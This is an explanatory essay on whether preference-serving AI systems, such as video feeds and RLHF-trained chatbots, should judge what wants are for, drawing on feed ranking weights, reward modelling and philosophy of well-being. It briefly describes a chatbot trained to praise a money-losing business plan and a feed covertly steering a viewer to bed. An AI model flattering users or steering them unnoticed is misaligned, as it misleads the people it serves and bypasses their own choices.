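# Whether AI systems that serve people's preferences should judge what those preferences are for

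## What it means for an AI system to serve a preference

Many AI systems exist to give people what they want. A recommender system picks the videos, posts or products a person sees next, and its designers tune it on records of what people clicked, watched and bought. A chatbot answers requests in ordinary language, and its developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers. Both are designed to satisfy preferences, meaning people's rankings of one option above another. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are fulfilled, a view known as the preference satisfaction theory. Others reply that whether fulfilling a preference makes her life better depends on what the preference is for. Designers of AI systems face a practical version of this dispute when they decide whether a system should consider what a preference is for when serving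 it.

For most requests the answer makes no difference. Someone who asks for a bread recipe should get a bread recipe. Four other cases are harder:

- An employee asks a chatbot to help him take revenge on a colleague who claimed credit for his work.
- A viewer lets a video feed run for another hour at 1 a.m. on a work night.
- A founder shows a chatbot a business plan that loses money on every sale, and asks it to tell her how good the plan is.
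- A retired man wants help in recording the number on every lamp post in his city, for no purpose beyond having the list.

The employee wants someone else to lose out. The viewer may regret the hour the next morning, and the founder's wish for praise rests on a mistake about her plan. The list of lamp-posts harms nobody, but most people would struggle to see its point.

### How a feed infers what someone wants

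The viewer at 1 a.m. never tells the feed what to play, so the system has to estimate that from behaviour. The social network X publishes much of its code, which makes its method fairly easy to see. According to X's documentation for its For You feed (X, 2026), a model uses a person's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of each of fifteen reactions to a candidate post, including liking it, replying to it, lingering on it and blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

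Changing the weights in a ranking formula can change which post a user sees first. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives three of X's weights from 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model predicts a 0.40 chance that a user will like a friend's holiday photograph, a 0.04 chance that she will repost it and a 0.01 chance that she will reply. For a post that insults her football club, the chances are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the photograph 0.375 and the insult 0.445, so the insult ranks first. In August 2026 X published new weights, including 5.0 for a reply. If the other two weights are unchanged, the photograph scores 0.29 and the insult 0.19, so the photograph ranks first.

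The user is the same person throughout, and the predictions about her have not moved either. Li and Gao separate the two jobs: estimating reactions is forecasting, while deciding what each reaction is worth is "a judgment made by the platform". So a feed can ignore what posts are about and still rest on somebody's decision about which behaviour counts as wanting. (The published numbers may also differ from the ones in use. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 points where the running system depends on something missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.)

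Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of preference. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about YouTube's short videos, describes three people who watch the same long video to the end. One then scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike", but their watch time is the same.

*Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that around 2011–12 YouTube moved from relying on clicks to relying on watch time and session length. It may have done so because counting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because longer sessions carry more advertising, or both. Researchers have not settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks do.

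Chang and colleagues propose a correction. Their model first estimates how much of a person's reaction is explained by the video's length, her general habits and the circumstances of the session. It then looks for signs of consumption, active response and liking or disliking in the remainder, using satisfaction surveys among other evidence. In a live trial on YouTube, it raised a primary measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The method is a better way to tell whether she enjoyed the video. But the viewer at 1 a.m. may enjoy every minute and still wish when she wakes up that she had stopped. A survey sent that morning might capture some of this regret, though her reaction to a single video mostly won't.

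### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Chatbot developers ask people directly which responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second system that gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher.

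The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide to the method, presents it as the standard basis for reward models. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

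Suppose response $a$ praises the founder's business plan, response $b$ points out that each sale loses money, and 73 of 100 raters prefer $a$. Training adjusts the two scores until the formula predicts about 0.73, which happens when $a$ scores one point more than $b$. The chatbot is then trained to produce higher-scoring responses. If that training is strong enough, the chatbot can end up praising the plan nearly every time, even though 27 of the raters preferred the criticism.

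The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their reward scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of worth. If both responses to the founder were bad, the comparison would still rank one above the other.

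The label also omits the reason for the choice, which may be a poor one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters may favour a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. The rater is usually not the founder and loses nothing if the business fails. Sometimes the rater is a prompted language model rather than a person, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) observes. When a rater compares two revenge plans for the employee, the colleague has no say, and his interests count only if the rater considers them.

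Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for language models that serve long-term well-being. They point out that raters judge a response within a single session. Regret, or progress towards a goal, may show up weeks later and is hard to trace to one reply. Developers therefore train on the signal they have, which is immediate approval.

### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

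A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as clicking, watching or buying. A stated preference is one she reports when asked. An informed preference is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. Feeds rely mainly on revealed preferences. RLHF is harder to classify. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats raters' direct comparisons as stated preferences, while other researchers trace the method to the economic theory of revealed preference. By the definitions here, the comparisons are stated preferences because the rater is answering a question, but her preference is about a response, not about how her own life should go.

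People's reported interests only partly match what they do. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed in their profiles with the categories they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was on their list, but shuffling the lists among readers still gave a match for 62%. The study also measured the overlap between each reader's whole list and her most-clicked categories, as the number of categories in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for shuffled lists. So the profiles carry some information, mostly about a reader's main interest. A click may be a lapse, and a profile may describe the reader someone would like to be, so these figures don't show which record to believe when the two disagree.

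Informed preferences are even harder to identify, because no log contains them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system should link preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed", and should give more weight to choices that followed longer deliberation. Someone still has to estimate what people would prefer under those conditions. The founder presumably cares more about having a profitable business than about being told she has one, so she would probably prefer criticism if she knew about the losses. The employee's informed preference is much less clear, because he may know exactly what his colleague did, sleep on it, and still want revenge just as much.

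Part of the trouble is that preference is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "thin" concept. Formally, a preference is only an ordering of two options, and it can stand for a tendency to choose, a feeling of liking or a considered judgment. The viewer at 1 a.m. might choose the next video without much liking it, while judging that she ought to be asleep. A system that stores her preference as one number merges the three.

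### Judging a want and acting on the judgment

A want can be assessed procedurally, by how it arose or whether it would survive information and reflection, or substantively, by what it is a want for. The founder's wish for praise fails a procedural test because it depends on her not knowing about the losses. The employee's wish for revenge may pass every procedural test but is open to a substantive objection, since it is a wish that another person suffer. The retired man has all the facts about lamp posts and has thought it over, so his want passes a procedural test. It might fail a substantive one if the assessor thinks that some pursuits are worthless even when they do no harm, though of the four cases this is where substantive assessment looks most like snobbery.

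After judging a preference, the system still has to decide what to do. Suppose a video service knew that its viewer would regret watching for another hour. It could comply and play the next video, inform her that it is 1 a.m. and that she has been watching since ten, ask whether she wants to go on, or decline and stop the feed. It could also steer her, for instance by ranking duller videos higher so that she goes to bed without having decided to. These options differ a great deal in how much they leave to her. A reminder takes her only a second to read and leaves the choice with her. Steering may work better than the other options, partly because she may never notice it.

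Anderson and colleagues argue that chatbots make too little use of the middle of this range, because training for compliance leaves them either going along with the user or bluntly refusing. They want users to choose among explicit roles: a concierge who carries out the request, a collaborator who thinks it through with the user, and a coach who challenges it. The coach must give reasons, and the user can overrule it. Their examples of this behaviour include a therapist who doesn't accept every story a client brings and a parent who refuses a child's demand for candy. The therapist comparison fits the founder well, but the parent comparison fits her badly, because a parent has an authority over a child that no software company has over an adult.

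Compliance is harder to define for a feed. A chatbot can grant the founder's request or not, but the viewer asked for nothing in particular, and the feed must still put some video first. A ranking that follows her preferences is still different from one meant to change them, but both depend partly on the weights the company chooses.

The literature contains four positions on what a system should consider when serving a preference. Under content neutrality, the system should serve preferences without regard to what they are for. Under procedural assessment, it may consider only a preference's origins and whether the preference would survive reflection. Under substantive assessment, it should also consider the object of the preference in its own right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a fourth position, that a system should follow the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good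 assistant.

None of these determines whether the system should comply, inform, question, decline or steer. A person can think the lamp-post list is a waste of a retirement and still think a chatbot should help with it cheerfully. Someone who favours content neutrality can also think the chatbot should decline to help the employee, because the plan would injure the colleague. This reason concerns what the help would do, and would apply even if the employee meant the whole thing as a joke.

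### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) looks for these positions in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The researchers started with four influential papers on training models from human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. At least two of the researchers read each paper to answer the same 13 questions.

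Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described "values". Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% started from principles. And 87% used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system pursues the highest total of a single score.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences, and Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising because RLHF has maximisation built in. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance; a score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It runs low when most answers fall on one side, as they did here, and a version that adjusts for this gives 0.50. Even so, the 79% is less reliable than it looks.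 Agreement was better on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), supports the general picture. It found that definitions of value alignment, where papers gave one at all, were "diverse and often shallow".

Some papers are deliberately silent about the content of preferences. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues that describes its training method as "agnostic" about the user's preferences, provided there is enough feedback. This neutrality concerns what the method can learn, so a developer could accept it and still refuse to build a system that helps with revenge. Smart and colleagues also quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who set aside the hard philosophical questions about values because they think researchers can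 avoid catastrophic outcomes without answering them first. None of the review's 13 questions covered whether a paper argues that the content of a preference is irrelevant, so the review documents that researchers habitually work with preferences but not how many of them would defend content neutrality.

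## Whether getting what one wants is good whatever one wants

The retired man would be delighted to have his list of lamp posts. Whether the list would make his life go better is a question about well-being, which in philosophy means whatever is ultimately good for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether they want them or not.

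The preference satisfaction theory is a desire theory. Philosophers in this debate mostly write of desires rather than preferences, but the difference doesn't matter in most of the cases here. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that even the simplest form of the theory also implies that it is bad for us to want something that doesn't come about. Nearly all its defenders add that stronger wants count for more.

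The theory appeals to people mainly because it judges a life by the aims of the person living it. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind this is that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person's own. If a critic tells a keen darts player that her life is going badly because there is no opera in it, she can reasonably ask what opera has to do with her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls this the problem of alienation, since it's unclear why a person should care about her own good if it need not have any connection with what moves her.

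Desire theories also handle some cases better than simple hedonism does. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, recalls that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. A desire theorist can say that Freud's last months went better because he got what he wanted. She doesn't have to claim that thinking is valuable, since the theory depends only on facts about what people want or would want. That is convenient for anyone who has to serve many strangers and would rather not judge whether opera is better than darts.

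### The stranger and the addict

In a case other philosophers call the stranger on the train, Parfit imagines meeting someone who apparently has a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing about it. If getting what one wants is always good for one, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to see what he gains.

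Parfit's first repair is to count only desires about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory. To show which desires these are, he imagines being an exile who can never again have news of his children. If he simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, the theory doesn't count this as bad for him. But if he tried hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go wrong because of his mistakes, he has failed at something he wanted to do with his life. The theory counts this as bad for him even though he never finds out.

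This restriction makes the content of a want matter only in determining whether the want bears on the wanter's good. Whether the thing is *worth* wanting still plays no part. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, tries to avoid even this restriction. He points out that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own, and he uses this difference to decide which desires bear on the parent's welfare. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so on his account the recovery does not make Parfit better off.

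Parfit's second case involves desires that clearly concern one's own life. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning from then on with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The drug gives no pleasure, and missing a dose would be very painful, but you will have a free supply for life and never miss one. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you would always mildly regret having become one.

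If the morning craving has a strength of 10, and the standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 each day, then fulfilling the craving and frustrating the wish leaves a gain of 7 a day, or 2,555 over a year. A theory that adds up desires in this way implies that the injection made you better off. Parfit thinks this is wrong, and that one needn't be a hedonist to agree.

Parfit counts only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You globally prefer not to be an addict, and your morning cravings don't count separately because you took them into account when you formed that preference. Ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have would also exclude the cravings, but it would imply that agony isn't bad for someone in it, because she would prefer not to have her intense desire for it to end.

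Parfit's reason for ignoring the addict's cravings applies less clearly to the viewer at 1 a.m., although she looks like a mild version of the addict. Each new video satisfies a local want, while a preference about how her evenings should go might favour sleep. But the addict has, by stipulation, weighed the cravings, whereas the viewer may never have formed a view about her evenings, or may have formed one on New Year's Day without considering how tired she is after work.

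Appealing to global preferences also doesn't solve the problem of John Rawls's grass counter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined a man whose one pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and accepted that counting grass really would be this man's good. Parfit's version makes that harder to accept. His grass counter knows that he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, but still prefers to spend his whole life counting grass. Parfit also imagines a man who most wants a life of causing other people as much pain as he can without anyone finding out. Both men have informed preferences about a whole life. If such preferences determine what is best for a person, the Success Theory implies that each man's preferred life is best for him.

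### Correcting wants with information

Many ordinary wants are bad to satisfy because the person who has them is mistaken about something. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the preference satisfaction theory by how much correction they require. Actual versions count the preferences people happen to have, informed versions count only their informed preferences, and ideal versions require complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning.

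Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure for correcting desires, called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards her while she does it. Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and rational if it would survive or if the treatment would produce it. Someone who avoids all dogs because a terrier once bit him might lose the aversion after repeatedly and vividly recalling how many dogs have ignored him. Only the facts are allowed to change the desire, so a desire they can't change counts as rational however strange it is, even a desire to count blades of grass.

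Peter Railton held that something is good for a person if her fully informed and fully rational self would want her actual self to desire it (Zhuang, 2025, *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*). In a 1986 paper he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his own body and circumstances and with no failures of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

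It matters that the adviser is, in effect, choosing for someone else. A fully informed version of a tourist doesn't need a map, since he already knows every street, but he would want the actual tourist to have one. Fumagalli notes that even leading critics of these theories think it is better to ask what the informed person would want for the actual person than what he would want for himself.

### Whether anyone could compare whole lives

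Lonnie-Plus needs only some medical knowledge to choose between milk and water. The theory also has to cover choices between entire ways of living, and Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it is unworkable for those choices.

Take a woman who could stay on the small island where she was born or leave and become a surgeon. Her adviser has to know what each life would be like for her. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper that the writer Gwern posted on the forum LessWrong, divides the ways of finding out as follows:

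- **The adviser studies the lives without living them.** But some experiences may carry information that no description can convey, such as what it is like to spend forty years operating on people.
- **She lives them one after another and remembers each.** If she has already been a surgeon, she can't then live the island life as the islander would, because part of that life is never having known anything else.
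- **She lives them one after another and forgets each before starting the next.** Now she gets each life as it would really be. But the judgments she forms in different lives may conflict, and she needs some further reason to trust one of them over another.

There are replies at each stage. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation that the outline quotes, doubts that knowing what something is like is itself evaluative. If it isn't, an adviser might judge the surgeon's life from facts alone. Gwern objects to the demand that the adviser never err, since any moral theory would fail if its users had to be infallible. A commenter on the outline suggests that where informed advisers disagree about two lives, neither life is better. This last reply is less help to the islander, who presumably wanted an answer, but it seems fairly strong because a theory of well-being can leave some pairs of lives unranked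 and still establish that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk.

Sobel's deeper objection, in a line that Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations the adviser lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If so, removing them changes the person's capacity to value as well as what the person knows.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, developed this worry into two arguments, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her. For example, to grasp how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to feel for them. The woman herself may lack this empathy, so the adviser's wishes may matter no more to her than a chocolate-lover's order matters to someone who hates chocolate.

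Rosati's second argument is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change the chooser's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character on which to base a preference.

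Norlin thinks Rosati raises real difficulties without proving that the adviser couldn't exist. Rosati's first argument also depends on the principle that a thing can be good for someone only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments Rosati gives for this principle and found that none succeeds. But giving up the principle is awkward for a desire theorist, since much of the theory's appeal came from tying a person's good to what she cares about.

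An easier response is to lower the standard. Norlin points out that the objections don't apply to a theory on which the person need only know everything *she* is capable of knowing. Fumagalli similarly rejects ideal versions as untenable and defends informed ones, which tolerate incomplete information and some inconsistency. But Loeb, whom Gwern's outline quotes, objects to limiting the information to the science of a person's own day, because it makes her good depend on when she happens to live. By that standard, a woman who took up smoking in 1930 after reading all the available medical research would have had an informed preference for something that was damaging her lungs.

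### Why correct a want at all

If a person's wants *make* things good for her, it is puzzling why anyone would need to correct them. David Enoch made this point in a 2005 paper, which Gwern's outline quotes at length, using the example of a watch. We check a watch's batteries because its reading can differ from the actual time. If the reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and checking the batteries would serve no purpose. So a theorist who insists on correcting desires seems to be treating them as evidence of what is good for the person independently of her desires.

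Sobel's marriage example suggests an answer. The woman wanted to share her life with a man she thought was compatible with her, but she would be sharing it with a man who isn't. Information matters because it lets her desire respond to the actual option, and this needn't assume any standard of good marriages apart from what she cares about. The answer works well for mistakes of fact, but it gives no reason to correct the grass counter, who has made no such mistake.

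To be consistent, a desire theorist must therefore either accept corrected wants whatever they are for, even counting blades of grass, or stop correcting wants and try to show that the uncorrected theory was never as bad as it looked.

### Heathwood's defence of uncorrected wants

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, takes the second course. He counts only basic desires, those for something for its own sake. Each one a person fulfils adds its strength to her welfare, and each one that reality frustrates subtracts its strength:

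$$W = \sum_{\text{fulfilled}} s(d) \;-\; \sum_{\text{frustrated}} s(d)$$

Here $s(d)$ is the strength of desire $d$. Heathwood then separates what is bad in itself from what is bad all things considered. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. His desire has a strength of 5, and the resulting illness would frustrate later desires with a combined strength of 20. His total is 5 − 20 = −15 if he drinks and −5 if he goes thirsty, so drinking is worse for him by 10. The simple theory implies this without appealing to a fully informed adviser.

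Heathwood argues that quenching his thirst was still good in itself for the man who drank and fell ill. Up to the moment before the illness starts, the life in which he drank has gone better than the one in which he didn't. The same argument applies to someone who skips the dentist out of dread. Avoiding the drill is good in itself, but months of toothache outweigh it.

Heathwood also requires that a person still want a thing while she has it. This rules out many of the desires that advertising creates. Someone who watches infomercials late at night may want a vacuum-powered haircutting machine more than anything, but if she loses interest when it arrives, getting it does her no good. If she goes on liking it and can afford it, Heathwood says that she is better off, however the marketing produced her desire, because an objectionable origin isn't enough to make a desire defective.

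So far, bad desires are bad because of the other desires they frustrate. Heathwood doesn't say this about the grass counter, or about a terrorist who wants children to suffer and succeeds in making them suffer. If fulfilling these desires frustrates nothing else the person wants, he denies that it is bad for the person at all. People measure lives on several scales, including virtue, dignity and achievement as well as welfare. The terrorist's life is appalling on the scale of virtue, and the grass counter's ranks low on the scale of excellence. Both men may still be doing well. In the terrorist's case, Heathwood thinks this is partly why we are so angry: he is thriving and doesn't deserve to. (Whether a society should give such hostile wants any weight is a separate question from whether fulfilling them benefits the person who has them.)

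The argument about the terrorist is persuasive, but the one about the grass counter is harder to assess. Heathwood says that we could harm the man by stopping him from counting, but almost any theory of welfare implies this, since stopping him would make him wretched. A more revealing test keeps the satisfaction fixed. Suppose parents could choose whether their child will grow up to love counting grass or to love mathematics, and the child would be equally keen and successful either way. Most parents would choose mathematics, and many would say they chose it for the child's sake. Heathwood would reply that we want more than welfare for the people we love, including that they achieve something. This reply is consistent, but it means that neither side can settle the matter by collecting more intuitions about such cases.

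A desire to be badly off can lead to a paradox purely because of its content. Suppose a guilty man wants to be badly off and takes a miserable job to punish himself. Normally his daily frustrations outweigh this one fulfilled desire, so the theory correctly counts him as badly off. But suppose his frustrations come to −6, and his desire that his welfare be below zero has a strength of 10. If that desire is fulfilled, his total rises to +4, so it isn't fulfilled. If it isn't fulfilled, his total stays below zero, so it is. Heathwood answers that the puzzle isn't specific to his theory, because anyone who accepts that people have desires faces the same kind of puzzle about a person whose only desire is that none of his desires be fulfilled.

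Parfit's addict exposes a bigger gap. Heathwood sets the case aside in a footnote, but his formula seems to imply that the injections benefit the addict, who still wants each one as he gets it. Heathwood's later paper *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* distinguishes being disposed to pursue a thing from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only the second. The addict might not be genuinely attracted to injections that bring no pleasure and that he wishes he didn't need, and the same might be true of a good deal of scrolling. Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory of 2005 is probably false, because it can't handle the case of the stranger.

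### Goods that don't depend on wanting

Parfit's sample list of objective goods includes moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include betrayal, deception, loss of liberty or dignity, and sadistic pleasure. On such a theory, the grass counter is missing something that would be good for him, and the pleasure the undetected sadist gets is one of the bad things.

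An objective list theory and an informed-desire theory might agree about every actual person, since perhaps everyone who knew the facts would want knowledge and would want not to be deceived. The theories would still disagree about why deception is bad for people. A desire theorist thinks it is bad for them because they don't want it, while a list theorist thinks they don't want it because it is bad for them. Parfit thinks imagined cases matter here even if nobody ever spends a lifetime counting blades of grass. A desire theorist who concedes that the grass counter's preference would be bad for him has conceded that something other than preference decides what is good.

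Fumagalli is less troubled, answering that every theory of welfare has contested cases and that supporters of informed preferences can reasonably disagree about desires for things that seem worthless. That is a fair defence of using informed preferences in most practical work, where people want health, money and decent housing, but it leaves open whether the grass counter's life is good for him.

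A list of goods still leaves the darts player asking what opera has to do with her, which is the problem that made desire theories attractive in the first place. Parfit ends by suggesting a way to combine the two. Perhaps knowledge and love have little or no value for someone who doesn't want them, and getting what one wants has little or no value when the object is worthless. What is good for a person would then be engaging in worthwhile things while strongly wanting to. Philosophers now call such theories hybrid theories, and *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* gives two reasons for their popularity: they avoid the problem of defective desires, and they are less alienating than a bare list. But they also imply that a woman too depressed to want her friends' company would get little or nothing from having it, though this may be when it does her the most good.

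### Wants that fit themselves to poor options

Unlike grass counters, people who have learned to want little because they could get little are common. Philosophers call their preferences adaptive. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks whether the fox loses anything by going without them, given that he no longer wants them. It seems wrong to justify keeping grapes from him by citing a preference he has only because he couldn't get any.

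Elster objects to how the preference arose. The fox changes his mind through a process he isn't aware of, which eases his frustration. The objection doesn't apply to a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less, or to a person who moves from the city to the country and, having tried both, prefers the country. The test is procedural, so it can be applied without judging the value of grapes.

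Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum wrote about much worse cases. Sen argued in the 1980s that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so a measure based on their desires makes their deprivation look slight. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers did, although women there were at a serious disadvantage in food and medical care. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades, watched men move on to better-paid work that was closed to women, and regarded this as how things were.

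Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that we should look at what people are actually able to do and be, such as eating enough or moving about safely. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities. Hers is a cautious list theory, because she wants people to have these options but not to be made to use them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may still choose to fast.

Critics sometimes overlook that a desire theorist can treat Jayamma's lack of complaint as weak evidence that her situation is good for her. Parfit argues that being glad of a choice proves little. If he stayed at home to read *King Lear*, he might never regret it, but he might equally never have regretted going to the party. If a lack of regret showed that a choice was the better one, each evening would have been better than the other. So he also counts the preferences he would have had in the alternative, and how strong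 they would have been. By this test, Jayamma's lack of complaint has to be weighed against how glad she would have been of skilled work and good pay, which might have been far more.

Parfit's answer to the case of the addict, which was to let global preferences overrule local cravings, makes things worse here. A hungry woman who accepts her lot may have a global preference for the life she leads, even though she goes without the food and rest she wants every day. Heathwood's sum would include those daily frustrations, but a theory that counts only her global preference would leave them out. It isn't obvious which kind of preference should take priority in general.

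Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against concluding that deprived people can't judge their own lives. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may know that she is hungry. If her safety and standing in the household depend on them, feeding them first may be her best option. Someone who treats her behaviour as proof of a damaged will has misread it, and may take away the protection it gives her.

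Khader still thinks preferences deserve suspicion if they conflict with basic flourishing, arose in conditions hostile to it, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to reflect. This test is substantive, because it requires some account of flourishing. She recommends working out with the people concerned what they want and why, and then improving their options. Her case against hasty diagnosis looks right, and it applies especially to an observer who sees only people's choices and not their circumstances. Such an observer could not tell whether the hungry woman at dinner is self-effacing or shrewd.

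### What each theory implies about content

The retired man is well informed and wants his list for its own sake, so his case is a useful test of where the theories differ.

| Theory | Does what a want is *for* affect the wanter's own good? | The lamp-post list |
|---|---|---|
| Simple preference satisfaction | Only through effects on the person's other wants | Good for him |
| Success Theory | Yes, but only in that the want must be about his own life | Good for him, since completing it is his own project |
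| Global preferences | Yes, but only in that the want must be about his life or a large part of it | Good for him if it belongs to the retirement he wants |
| Informed preferences | Only if information would change the want | Good for him |
| Hybrid theory | Yes: the thing must be both worthwhile and wanted | Of little value, unless compiling it is worthwhile |
| Objective list | Yes: the object's value is what counts | Depends on whether the list includes trivial knowledge |

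The last row leaves out a difficulty for list theorists. A complete record of a city's lamp posts is knowledge of a sort, and compiling it takes patience and some skill. To exclude it, list theorists have to say which knowledge is worth having, and people tend to choose the kinds that interest them.

Even if the retired man's list is worthless, refusing to help him may not do him any good. On a hybrid theory, he gains little from a worthier pursuit unless he comes to want it, so taking away the lamp posts leaves him with nothing in their place. Parfit's objective list also counts the loss of liberty as bad for people, and that loss would count against whatever he gained by giving up his lamp posts.

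## How welfare economists decide which preferences count

Heathwood accepts that a terrorist may be thriving when his plans succeed. Anyone who chooses for a whole society still has to decide whether the terrorist's satisfaction is a reason to help him. Welfare economists, who compare policies by how well off they leave people, have argued about this for decades. A company whose AI system serves millions of users has the same problem, since some users want things at other people's expense.

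### Why economists measure welfare by choice

Early economists thought of utility as happiness. In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern price theory, explained buying and selling as attempts to get the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes how this changed with Vilfredo Pareto and especially with a book that John Hicks published in 1939. Economists began to explain behaviour by preferences and kept utility only as a convenient way to record them. Harsanyi gives two reasons for the change. Economists no longer had to defend a psychology in which people pursue only pleasure, and they could observe what people choose, whereas judging happiness depends on introspection.

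Harsanyi also thinks happiness is the wrong measure, because parents who sacrifice for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and because people want real success rather than a convincing illusion of it. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, likewise advises economists to keep measuring welfare by preference satisfaction, partly because "happiness" is ambiguous. He also rejects the proposal to add up momentary pleasures, which is roughly what a video feed would do if it maximised enjoyment one video at a time.

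Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers are the proper judges of what an economy should produce. If people would rather buy darts than opera tickets, an economist has no business marking the economy down for making darts. Cost-benefit analysts apply the principle by asking how much people would pay. If a hundred neighbours would each pay up to £10 for a small park that costs £900, the park passes by £100, whether they want it for birdwatching or for barbecues. (It also passes if the rich neighbours would pay £50 and the poor ones almost nothing, which is a well-known weakness of the method.)

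The weak Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better for society. Under the strong form, the first is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the second. Neither form involves comparing one person's gain with another's loss, so economists who distrust such comparisons can accept both.

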